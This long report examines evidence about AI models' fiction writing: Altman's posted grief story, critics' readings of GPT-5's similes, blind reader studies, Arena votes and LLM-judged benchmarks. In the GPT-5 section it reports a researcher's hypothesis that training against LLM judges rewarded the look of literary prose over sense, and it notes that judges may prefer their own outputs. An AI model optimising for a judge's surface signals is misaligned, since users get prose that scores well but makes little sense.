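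The narrator makes these excuses openly. It has no kitchen and no sense of smell, so it only suggests what a kitchen scene might contain. It says "My missing is mimicry", so a reader who finds its sorrow unconvincing can decide that it is meant to be. The same flat sentence would be a fault if Kai's brother narrated the story. Winterson praised the story for reflecting on its limits, which shows how well the excuse can work.

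Iversen, on the other hand, called metafiction the "ultimate stress test" for a language model, because it requires reflection on who is telling the story and what storytelling is. Both views can be right. Metafiction is hard to do well, but a mediocre attempt is easier to defend than a mediocre realistic story. A prompt about two sisters clearing out their father's house would have been more revealing, because the model would have had to describe the kitchen and write the sisters' dialogue.

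### Images that other models also produce

A reader can't tell from one story whether a striking image is a choice or a habit. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist addressed this problem in the essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", which lists similar images from two unrelated models. An odd comparison between an abstract idea and a physical object can impress a reader once, but when the same kind of comparison keeps appearing, and an unrelated model produces it too, it looks like a mechanical response to any request for literary prose.

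A writer at Scale found the same problem by giving Altman's prompt to more than a dozen models from six companies. Many of the stories shared elements with OpenAI's, including blinking cursors, fingers on keyboards, dim or empty rooms and humming. The writer also objected to OpenAI's story comparing grief to stones, salt and the ocean, which are clichés in human writing too.

The plots were also alike. In the story by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a widower talks to an AI that plays his late wife's favorite music, and the AI writes him a story about a woman who talks to an AI version of her dead brother. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about a grieving person and an AI that works with memories. Some overlap was inevitable because the prompt asked for AI and grief, but a chatbot that imitates the dead is only one way to combine the two, and three companies' models all wrote something close to it.

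Humming was common in other models' answers to the same prompt, which changes how much the image of the humming server farm counts as evidence. Feldman and Ingram disagreed about whether the image suited its sentence, but neither could have known from that sentence how common humming was.

### What one chosen story can show

If Altman reported the prompt accurately and nobody edited the result, the post shows that an OpenAI model could write a 1,170-word story that some accomplished writers found moving.

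One good story does not show how often the model could write one. If only one in 50 of its stories were this good, someone who generated 100 would still have an 87% chance of finding at least one to post. Altman did not say how many he had read. When the interviewer brought up the story in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published the same month, Altman spoke about creative models in general. Sometimes a model doesn't create quite what you wanted, he said, "And that's okay, you click it again." Trying again is a sensible way to use a creative tool, but a story chosen that way would be better than the model's average.

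Nobody outside OpenAI knows what other instructions, if any, the model had. The narrator says its instructions include "above all, be original", but Altman's prompt doesn't ask for originality. Iversen took this as a sign of hidden instructions or training. Phelan suggested that a request for something literary and metafictional might imply originality. The model could also have made the instruction up, as it made up Mila, so the line is weak evidence of hidden instructions. Such instructions would still matter, because a user who typed the same prompt into a released product might get a different kind of story.

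The post is even weaker evidence of progress. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 about two weeks earlier, but Altman did not post GPT-4.5's answer to the same prompt. The closest substitute is Scale's comparison, which included other OpenAI models. Its writer judged the unreleased model's story and Gemini's the strongest, which implies that the unreleased model beat the older OpenAI models in the test. But this was one person's opinion of very few stories, and the writer knew which model had written each one. The writer also chose the better of two responses from several of the other models, while Altman could have chosen from any number.

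Altman had reasons to choose the story carefully. Iversen pointed out that OpenAI was seeking investment that month and signed its largest funding round yet at the end of it. He read Altman's post both as marketing and as a story about a man moved by his own machine. Santiago Cortes, reviewing the story for ArtReview, wrote that Altman "needs us to like him and his software". Neither critic could know Altman's motives. He may well have been struck by the story, but that would not make it any more typical of the model's writing.

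OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what became of the model. When Every updated the page with Purohit's essay in June 2026, the introduction still left open whether the model was GPT-5 or had never been released.

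## Close readings of GPT-5's fiction

People outside OpenAI could not prompt the model behind the grief story, but anyone could ask GPT-5 for story after story once it was released in August 2025. OpenAI had promised "literary depth and rhythm" from the model. One employee credited it with the "best writing quality of any model", while Roon, who had run the company's creative writing project, thought it made little sense to call writing better or worse and preferred to call GPT-5's "interesting, novel, highly controllable". Zvi Mowshowitz collected both remarks in the concluding part of *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

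Roon also wrote that GPT-5's thinking version, which reasons before it answers, used ideas similar to those in a demonstration Altman gave in March, presumably the grief story. That connects the methods but doesn't show that the two models were the same.

### Counting the German language's teeth

The best-known close reading came from Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. In August 2025 he tested GPT-5's storytelling and found that the prose sounded literary but often made no sense. In one passage, the narrator adjusts a microphone filter as if to "count the German language's teeth".

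A comparison that begins with "as if" should help a reader picture an action or understand the reason for it. Adjusting a microphone filter means moving a small screen slightly in front of the mouth, while counting teeth means looking into an open mouth and keeping a tally. The two actions don't look alike and have different purposes. If the narrator had moved the filter as if straightening a nervous guest's tie, the reader could at least picture a small, careful movement close to someone's face.

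Three readings each explain part of the image. The filter and the teeth both relate to the mouth, and people use their teeth to make some sounds, but a microphone filter usually softens the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "b", which speakers make with their lips. The teeth could also stand for the harshness of German, but that wouldn't explain counting them. A German reader might think of the idiom "to feel someone's tooth", which means to question a person closely. That would explain the teeth, but not the filter, because adjusting one isn't a way to question someone.

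Feldman had made a similar complaint about the humming server farm in the grief story, which he thought was a good image applied to the wrong thing. Heilig's example is worse, because it's hard to think of anything its image would suit.

Heilig thought GPT-5 wrote this way because OpenAI had trained it against LLM judges, which rewarded the signals of literary writing more than sense. His evidence was about how language models judge prose. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, praised prose of this kind, and GPT models gave high marks to near-total nonsense in his later experiment, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). It is still a guess that OpenAI used such judges to train GPT-5 to write fiction and that they caused the fault.

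It is a reasonable guess, since xAI and DeepSeek both described using language models to score answers during training. Roon said that OpenAI had tried new methods for improving writing and that GPT-5 was "overcooked in certain ways" because post-training is difficult, but did not say what had scored the stories. A model might also favor the kind of prose it writes for a simpler reason. GPT-5 and its judges learned from much of the same text, so they could share a preference for obscure images even if no judge had ever graded GPT-5's work.

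A user of OpenAI's developer forum noticed the same fault but blamed temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, the user complained that the thinking version's stories contained "light nonsense". The user switched to GPT-5-chat, a different version, set its temperature to zero and found that most of the problems went away. Either change could have caused the improvement. The user also thought the thinking version made interesting plot decisions and liked that it would write several thousand words at once.

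### Good sentences among failed similes

Other readers found the same kind of fault but liked more of the rest. For several years, Trevor Cappallo had asked each major new model for a short story about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control. GPT-5's story, its only reply to the request, was the first that Cappallo wanted to finish, and Cappallo read it twice.

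This was a fairer test than OpenAI's poems because Cappallo had no product to sell and did not choose the best of several stories. But Cappallo knew which model was writing and compared the story with older ones from memory.

The people who discussed the story on the forum LessWrong had read an edited version. In the comments on *GPT-5 writing a singularity scenario*, Cappallo mentioned having polished the text "so it wouldn't read as slop", while leaving the lines of a character called Sable almost unchanged. One commenter found the phrasing surprisingly good and Sable well drawn, but the story repetitive as a whole. Another thought it better than most AI writing but still predictable and "averaged out". The praise for Sable is the best evidence about GPT-5's own writing, since those lines were closest to the original.

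Cappallo then had GPT-5 write a darker story and quoted a passage in which a machine, talking through a desk speaker, offers to "adjust" the narrator's brother. The narrator objects, feels "like an insect yelling at a microscope", and thinks, "Language is not the right weapon but it's the only one I carry everywhere."

Cappallo called the last sentence terrific and the simile nearly right. The simile partly works because an insect under a microscope is small, helpless and being examined. But the machine in this scene is doing the examining, so the insect should be yelling at the person looking through the microscope rather than at the microscope. The sentence about language works better because it follows from the narrator's attempt to argue with something that won't be argued with.

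Cappallo found that GPT-5 now consistently produced such good lines, but that slightly off or plainly bad similes came up much more often. Heilig and Cappallo therefore disagree less than their overall opinions suggest. This writing will please readers looking for a line worth keeping, but not those who expect every sentence to make sense.

### Imitations and a plot

In a comment that Mowshowitz included in the second part of *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the technologist Nabeel Qureshi wrote that GPT-5's thinking version had given him interesting and novel fiction for the first time. His example was a paragraph about buying a cold brew, written in the style of James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. He enjoyed its description of the coffee as "taxicoal black".

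Imitating *Finnegans Wake* is a test that suits GPT-5 unusually well. Joyce filled the book with invented words and puns that few people can fully explain, so a reader could easily mistake a meaningless image for a good imitation. Heilig's complaint would be very hard to make about such a paragraph.

A writer for the newsletter AI Sidequest gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 about 30 published items, had each model draw up a style guide from them, and asked each to finish a new item from notes and an opening paragraph. The writer thought GPT-4o failed completely, while GPT-5's version was far better and sounded much more like the writer, although its language was a little more dramatic. Further tests gave erratic results.

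Of these informal trials, this one comes closest to a fair comparison of new and old, since both models had the same material and task. But the task was to write a news item, with facts supplied by the notes and a voice supplied by earlier items, so the models had to invent very little.

Yudkowsky tested invention more directly by asking for the plot of a story in a comic series he writes. He wrote that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 both missed the point of such a story by a long way. The standard was high, since he had managed only three such plots himself. Because both models failed, the test can't show whether GPT-5 came closer than its predecessors.

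### Which GPT-5 wrote the story?

Many of these opinions are hard to compare because "GPT-5" was several models. ChatGPT had a fast version and a thinking version, and a router chose between them for each request unless the user picked one. According to Roon, only the thinking version had the real improvements in writing, and the router didn't always choose it. Roon advised people to select it themselves.

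The router was also broken for part of the release day, and Altman said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber." Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, warned that a user who asked for GPT-5 could get one of the best models or one of the worst, and that the model might change within a single conversation. Willison (2025) quoted that warning on August 9. OpenAI announced the same day that users could check which model had answered, but by then many people had posted their judgments of GPT-5.

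The versions of GPT-5 differed greatly in quality. Mowshowitz listed better writing as one of GPT-5's two big gains, yet thought the fast version was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Links For September 2025* (2025), noted that many requests had gone to a small, non-reasoning version that was, if anything, worse than o3.

Most people who used ChatGPT for free probably judged the fast version. Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the cheaper paid plan. A complaint about a GPT-5 story from August 2025 may therefore be a fair criticism of the product but provide little evidence about the model OpenAI thought wrote well.

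Routing can't explain all the criticism, however. The forum user who complained of light nonsense named the thinking version, which is the one Roon recommended.

### Missing GPT-4o

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users asked for it back, some of them because they wanted it for fiction, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. A user who posted *GPT-4o is superior to GPT-5 when it comes to creative writing* on OpenAI's forum had expected GPT-5 to be a better partner for developing stories and was disappointed, though pleased that it censored almost nothing. A Reddit user wrote that people missed GPT-4o mainly because it was better at creative work, and resented the suggestion that they only wanted its flattery.

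Such users had often worked with GPT-4o for months and knew what they wanted from it. A few quoted paragraphs from each model would have made their case much stronger, because without them other readers can't tell whether GPT-5's stories had weaker characters, stranger similes or just a style these users weren't used to.

Much of the anger was about how GPT-5 conversed. People complained that its answers were short, left out important information and sounded bored or rude. *Controversy surrounding OpenAI ChatGPT polarizes with new version*, a notice of a radio discussion from the German research institute CAIS, described the model as seeming less friendly, personal and emotional than GPT-4o. The sharpest critics were people who used ChatGPT as a friend or for therapeutic help. These complaints are not evidence about GPT-5's fiction, because a chatbot that seems cold in conversation can still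 write a warm character.

A novelist commenting on Mowshowitz's post had given ChatGPT a 94,000-word fantasy manuscript and asked for a glossary of the book's invented words. ChatGPT couldn't count the chapters, dropped the accents from names while converting the file, and kept offering creative advice that the novelist didn't want. Those are serious faults in a writer's assistant, but they don't show how well ChatGPT would write a scene.

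### How often, and more often than before?

Readers can check Heilig's objection to the line about the German language's teeth for themselves. The line shows that GPT-5 could write a sentence that sounded literary and made no sense, but a handful of stories is a poor guide to how common such sentences were. If only 40% of GPT-5's stories contained a senseless image, someone who read three would still have about a 6% chance of finding one in each.

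A critic who reads one story has no reason to object to a character named Elias or a lighthouse setting. Measuring how often such details recur takes many more stories than one critic can read closely. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four then-current models, using five prompts. At least one of 11 listed words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between models. The list included the names Elias and Mara, lighthouses, and professions such as clockmaker.

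The two researchers traced these words to preference data (examples of which answers people or models prefer) that companies probably used in post-training. The words were rare in published fiction and in the text models first learn from. This gives some support to the general idea behind Heilig's explanation, that post-training can implant a habit in a model's fiction. But this habit was a choice of names and settings, which doesn't stop a story, such as one about a clockmaker, from making sense.

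People would have to judge which similes fail, although a computer can count the lighthouses. To compare models, they would also need stories that older models wrote from the same prompts, and they might still disagree. In one online discussion, readers compared 50-word stories about a toaster that becomes sentient. One thought the story by text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, was much better than GPT-5's, and another thought GPT-5's was significantly better. A third preferred the early model's story because it felt "timid and small", while GPT-5's seemed written to impress.

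That last comment points to a problem with counting only failures, since a model that rarely attempts a simile will rarely write a bad one. If GPT-4o stated its characters' feelings plainly and GPT-5 used an image in every paragraph, GPT-5 could produce more nonsense and also more lines worth keeping. A useful count would record how many images each model attempted as well as how many failed, and readers would still have to decide whether the good ones made up for the bad.

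## Blind comparisons by readers, experts and the voting public

In *Bot or not*, published in the journal Judgment and Decision Making in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT. The readers rated their story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

Sears and Weisberg told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had. Some of these labels were false. Because both kinds of story appeared under both labels, the researchers could separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the label.

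Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Ratings rose by a further 3% when readers believed a person wrote the story. If the label matters equally for both kinds of story, AI stories would still score about 3% higher for quality when both are honestly labelled. These differences are small. If the human stories had averaged 4.0 out of 7 for quality, the AI stories would have averaged about 4.2.

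The 1,682 readers were enough to measure opinion of these six stories quite precisely, but three human stories are too few to represent human fiction. Even if people and ChatGPT wrote equally well on the whole, ChatGPT would have the better story in all three pairs one time in eight.

ChatGPT may also have taken its ideas from the human stories. *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), an article about the study in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, describes the AI stories as versions that the model generated from the three human ones. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes them more loosely, as stories on comparable themes. If ChatGPT started from finished stories, human authors supplied the ideas for both sets, and the ratings mostly compare how the stories were told.

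In two further experiments, 905 people read stories written by humans and by AI and guessed which were which. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, no better than chance. People who said they knew AI well guessed better, but people who said they had literary expertise did not. Holloway, in *News Summary*, a column for self-publishing authors, concluded that people immersed in creative work generally can't find the differences. But the participants rated their own expertise, and some may have counted reading many novels as expertise without ever having edited or taught fiction.

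Other research has often found that labeling text as AI-written affects how readers judge it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* summarizes 16 experiments that Justin Berg and other researchers ran with 27,000 people. Readers enjoyed identical text less when they thought AI was involved, even when the researchers made the AI seem more human or presented the work as a collaboration. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) compares this bias in people with the same bias in language models. The economist Martin Abel questions whether people who say they favor human authors act on that preference.

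### Small margins in other reader tests

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal blind test with eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and some by human authors, including Lawrence. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reported that the 964 voters rated the AI stories higher on average and ranked one of them first. As a group, the voters correctly identified whether AI or a human wrote three of the stories, were wrong about three and reached no clear verdict on two.

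A blind quiz in The New York Times drew far more people, with more than 86,000 readers comparing human and AI passages. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who report these figures, 54% preferred the AI passages. With that many votes, chance would almost never move the result more than half a percentage point from an even split, so the preference was real among those readers and for those passages. It was also slight, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 28 points.

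For *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the well-known Italian novelist Alberto Moravia without knowing who had written them. The AI stories did slightly better. With only 20 readers and one story by Moravia, this small difference is very weak evidence about who writes better.

Comparing such results by date doesn't reliably show progress, because the studies differ in their human stories and their readers. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported that ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones, and two years later the Villanova readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher than human ones. ChatGPT could have moved from slightly behind to slightly ahead because the human stories in the second study were weaker.

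### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with writers from MFA programs, and the result depended heavily on who was judging. For each of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, the writers and models received the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the new excerpt. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline.

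The researchers made 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt, and gave every pair to three MFA-trained readers and 19 general readers. In one task, readers chose the better-written excerpt. In another, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style.

The researchers reported the results as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than the votes behind them. Suppose readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p. The odds of choosing it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are (1 − p)/p. The odds ratio is the AI odds divided by the human odds:

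odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

For writing quality, the MFA-trained readers' odds ratio was 0.13, which the researchers described as roughly an eightfold preference for human work. By this formula, those readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, so they still clearly preferred the human writing.

In the table below, the percentages for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios. The researchers reported the percentages for specially trained models directly, and these fit the same conversion formula.

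| Readers and question | Chose prompted AI | Chose AI trained on one author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained, style | 29% | 74% |
| General, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General, style | 51% | 80% |

General readers and MFA-trained readers judged the same prompted excerpts. General readers preferred the model's prose to that of trained writers, but MFA-trained readers chose the human writing nearly three times in four. A company that tested only general readers could truthfully have announced that people preferred its model's prose.

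### What training on one author changed

For the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further on a small, specialized set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained a separate version of the model for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded from training the passages used for the writers' assignments, and a check for copied wording found little overlap.

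With both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned models won more than half the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. For 21 authors, the margin was unlikely to be due to chance. Imitations of authors with more published work were not noticeably better. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, excluding the human editing a publishable book would need.

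Fine-tuning accounts for only part of the rise from 27% to 58% among MFA-trained readers, because the 27% figure covers three models and 50 authors, while the 58% figure covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors. When the researchers compared results author by author, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of quality votes for 24 of the 30, with a median gain of 13.4 percentage points among all readers.

GPT-4o could thus write prose that trained writers preferred to their peers' work, but it didn't do so reliably from a prompt. The University of Michigan's School of Information made a similar point in *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), writing that imitation "isn't just about how advanced the technology is". The better fiction claimed in a release post could therefore come from a change in what the model learned in post-training, even if the model became no better at anything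 else.

The fine-tuned models succeeded at a narrow task, however. The excerpts were short and the instructions supplied the events, so the judges compared sentences, voice and the handling of a scene. The comparisons did not test whether a model could invent a plot or keep a character consistent for 200 pages.

### Why experts and general readers disagreed

Part of the explanation is that MFA-trained readers disliked the features that make AI prose recognizable. When the researchers ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, it flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the more likely Pangram rated a text to be AI writing, the less often MFA-trained readers chose it. General readers reacted to those features much less, if at all.

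The density of clichés, one such feature, accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices. Three measures of style together accounted for about 25%, so most of what bothered the experts was something the researchers had not measured. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of the experts' choices.

Experience may explain why the groups noticed different things. A writing student who has read hundreds of workshop drafts may be tired of a phrase that still seems vivid to someone who reads a few novels a year. The psychologist Cameron Jones, who did not work on the Villanova study, gave Il Foglio an explanation based on the models instead, saying that they learn to resemble an "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who appeals to nearly everyone. Companies that train models on the preferences of ordinary users are likely to get prose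 that suits those users.

The experts may also have favored writers with training like their own. The 28 MFA-trained readers had written the human excerpts, and although nobody judged their own work, they may have recognized the habits of writing programs. But this bias can't have been very strong, because the same readers preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to their colleagues' work.

The experts also agreed with one another more after fine-tuning. Their kappa for writing quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, while the general readers' kappa was only 0.12. The 28 experts largely agreed about which excerpts were better, so their 58% means that the AI had written somewhat more than half of those, not that they were choosing almost at random.

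### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

All these studies compare AI with people. Text Arena, the leaderboard xAI cited when it released Grok 4.1, compares models with one another and has a separate ranking for creative writing. The company Arena, formerly LMArena, runs it.

Any visitor to the site can vote. The visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, as Contrary Research explains. The site then reveals the models' names and ignores any vote cast after that. The votes produce Elo-style ratings.

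Public voting is blind and compares old models with new ones, both of which a fair test needs. It also helps that voters choose the prompts rather than the company being tested, but a request for a funny birthday poem can count as creative writing just as a request for a ghost story can. Nobody checks that voters read both answers to the end, and the ranking doesn't separate novelists' votes from those of casual visitors.

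Longer answers and heavy formatting can win votes for reasons unrelated to their content. Arena's rankings can include a correction called style control, which estimates how much extra length, headings, lists and bold type raise an answer's chance of winning, and removes that advantage from the ratings. The correction is harder to interpret for fiction. A 1,200-word story may beat a 600-word one because its length impressed the voter, or because the extra length left room to develop a second character. Style control also can't remove any advantage from ornate prose.

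### The ranking in November 2026

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 425 models for creative writing, with about 1.5 million votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with a rating of 1,525. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,521, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,518 each. The top 15 also included one model from Meta but none from OpenAI.

The leaders are nearly tied. A four-point lead means voters would prefer Claude Fable 5.2 to Gemini 4 Argon about 51 times in 100. Even against the 15th-place model, 43 points behind, it would win only about 56 times in 100. Two days earlier, Arena had shown Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,529 points and a nine-point lead.

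Ratings based on few votes are much less certain. On a smaller ranking, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the model in second place had 425 votes and a margin of error of 31 points, so its true position could have been anywhere from first to 27th. A company that announces a new model's rank within days of release may be relying on a similarly uncertain rating.

Newer Anthropic models don't always score higher on Arena. Claude Fable 5 had 1,501 points, Fable 5.1 had 1,492 and Fable 5.2 had 1,525. The nine-point drop is small enough to be noise, and Arena tested Fable 5 at a lower effort setting than the other two. The 33-point rise from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is more convincing, but with that gap voters would choose the newer model only about 55 times in 100.

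### Did OpenAI's newer models win more votes?

The same ranking includes many of OpenAI's older models, so readers can check several of the company's claims against people's votes. "High" in the table refers to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| OpenAI model | Released | Place in creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | 203 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 71 |
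| ChatGPT-4o, updated | March 2025 | 92 |
| GPT-5 Chat | August 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 (High) | August 2025 | 163 |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | November 2025 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | December 2025 | 145 |

OpenAI's claim for GPT-4.5 is well supported. The company's testers had preferred the model to GPT-4o on creative requests, and Arena's voters ranked it far above the first version of GPT-4o and also above the updated one.

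The voters' rankings do not support OpenAI's claims about GPT-5's writing. Both the chat and reasoning versions ranked below GPT-4.5 and the updated GPT-4o, which gives some support to the users who wanted GPT-4o back for their fiction. OpenAI had also called GPT-5 state-of-the-art in writing, but two rivals already available at its release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, ranked higher, at 61st and 63rd. Voters placed the reasoning version of GPT-5 below the chat version, although Roon had recommended the reasoning version for writing.

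GPT-5.2 fell well below both GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.5, which is consistent with Altman's own criticism of it. The two kinds of evidence are independent, though Altman was presumably thinking of writing in general, not fiction specifically.

xAI's claim of progress fares better. Grok 4.1 stood 80th and its reasoning version 85th, while Grok 4 was 123rd. The language model that scored xAI's chosen writing benchmark had also preferred the newer Grok, and here people agreed with it about the direction of the change, if not necessarily its size.

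These rankings don't show how far apart the models are, and a gap of 20 places can represent a small difference in ratings where many models are close together. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 may seldom have appeared in the same vote, because OpenAI was retiring the older model when the newer one arrived. The rating system can still compare them through opponents they both faced, but only if voters' tastes and requests stayed roughly the same. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also records changes to the method, so a single day's list is safer to use than ratings copied from old announcements.

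### New models and trained judges

Arena's voters compare new releases with old ones, but their votes mostly reflect the taste of whoever visits the site. Chakrabarty and colleagues used trained judges, but the models they tested are now old. The 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro rank between 165th and 241st in creative writing on Arena. Newer models might do much better with MFA-trained readers, or they might have improved only at pleasing general readers.

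Testing a new model directly against its predecessor would not be expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA-trained readers $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality, and at that rate 300 comparisons would cost $2,250. To test plotting as well as prose, a company could give both models the same openings and have the readers rank the endings. Asano and Bastos used a similar task in *How Creative is AI writing?*, with 25 Japanese stories and 58 judges who had backgrounds in creative writing.

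## Benchmarks in which language models score fiction

Using language models to judge fiction costs far less than using trained readers. xAI cited one such benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, for Grok 4.1. Running a new model through it costs about $10, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation.

The two widely cited benchmarks of this kind are Samuel Paech's Creative Writing v3 and one by Lech Mazur. In Mazur's, models write very short stories that include assigned elements. Both developers publish rankings, but they score the stories differently.

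### From one story to a rating

The 32 prompts in Creative Writing v3 target things language models tend to do badly, such as humor, romance, keeping track of where people and objects are, and writing as an unusual narrator. Paech wanted to expose weaknesses so that the judge would have bigger differences to detect. The purpose, according to the documentation, is "not to help models write their best".

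Suppose one prompt asks for a comic story narrated by a vending machine. A new model writes three stories for it, as it does for every prompt. The judge first grades each story on its own, using criteria such as character development, prose quality and how well the story follows the prompt. These grades produce the model's rubric score.

The rubric score gives a first estimate of the model's Elo rating, and the software then matches the model against others with similar ratings. The judge compares the vending machine story with another model's answer to the same prompt. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions for this step. The judge must choose a winner on each of nine criteria, with no draws, and use plus signs to show the size of the difference. The criteria include insight into character, originality, coherence and atmosphere. Three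 others cover how well a story avoids clichés, showy vocabulary and "gratuitous metaphor or poetic overload".

Motwani and colleagues, who adapted these instructions for their own experiments, add up the plus signs each story receives. If the vending machine story won six criteria with ten plus signs in total and lost three with five, they would count that as a win by ten to five. The benchmark itself uses the margins in Glicko, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The software repeats the matches until the model's rating settles.

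Finally, the software rescales all the ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 has 1,500 points and a small model called Ministral 3B has 200. If the rescaling is linear, a model with raw rating r ends up with

published rating = 200 + 1,300 × (r − r_M) / (r_D − r_M)

where r_M and r_D are the raw ratings of Ministral 3B and DeepSeek-R1. This keeps the scale steady as new models arrive, but it means that the ordinary Elo formula no longer converts a gap into an exact chance of winning. For example, if the two fixed models were 800 raw points apart, rescaling would stretch every gap by about 60%. Grok 4.1's gain of about 600 points over earlier Grok models would then be about 370 raw points, and its expected share of wins would be 89% instead of 97%.

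### What the judge doesn't see

The software cuts each text to 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, so that longer stories don't win because of their length. The judge is instructed not to penalize a story for breaking off. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores don't reflect how well longer stories end. OpenAI's grief story had about 1,170 words, so the cut would remove more than a third of it, including the scene at the window.

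The benchmark also corrects for the order in which the judge sees the two stories, according to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026). According to the benchmark's documentation, it does not correct for self-preference. This matters because the judge has been one of Anthropic's Claude models, and the ranking also includes Claude models.

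The exact model used as the judge has varied. In September 2025, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* named Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. Two months later, xAI named the same model as the prescribed judge for EQ-Bench3, a related test of emotional intelligence, but did not name the judge for its writing score. The Japanese guide names Claude Sonnet 4, and Schapiro and colleagues, writing in May 2026, say only "Claude Sonnet". Scores from different dates may therefore not be comparable.

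Even with one judge, models can get the same rating for different reasons. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* describes a small Llama model trained to produce varied answers as well as good ones. Compared with models with similar Elo ratings, the model did best on originality and avoiding clichés. A reader who cares mostly about believable characters would therefore learn more from the separate criteria than from the overall rating.

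### GPT-5 and Grok 4.1

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, on its release in August 2025, scored 90.30 on Creative Writing v3. That put it ahead of OpenAI's older o3, which scored 87.65, and of two rivals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 86.00 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with 83.75. These are evidently rubric scores, since the benchmark's leading Elo ratings are well above 1,000.

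These scores supported OpenAI's claim better than the company's hand-picked poems did. All four models answered the same prompts, and GPT-5 beat an older OpenAI model and two rivals. A Claude judge ranked a Claude model last, which self-preference can't explain. However, the scores don't include GPT-4.5.

Arena's voters reached nearly the opposite conclusion, ranking Gemini 2.5 Pro well above both versions of GPT-5. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Arena's visitors write their own, while Paech chose his to be difficult for language models. The Claude judge may also have given higher scores for features of GPT-5's prose that people didn't like, as Heilig suspected.

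Grok 4.1's reasoning version had a rating of 1721.9 and came second to an early GPT-5.1 at release. The non-reasoning version had a rating of 1708.6, according to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, so the judge rated the two similarly.

LLM Stats, which collects benchmark results, ranks the two Grok models first and second among 13 models. A Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba is third, with 87.5. Its score is evidently a rubric score, while Grok's are Elo ratings, so the list can't show which company's model did better. Qwen's score is almost the same as the 87.65 reported for o3, but the two are comparable only if they came from the same judge.

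### Ten ingredients in 500 words

Mazur's benchmark gives every model the same lists of required elements. Each list has a character, an object, a central concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. For example, a model might have to write a wry story about forgiveness in which a stubborn beekeeper repairs a cracked compass in a flooded theater in the time between two trains, using a required method and motivation.

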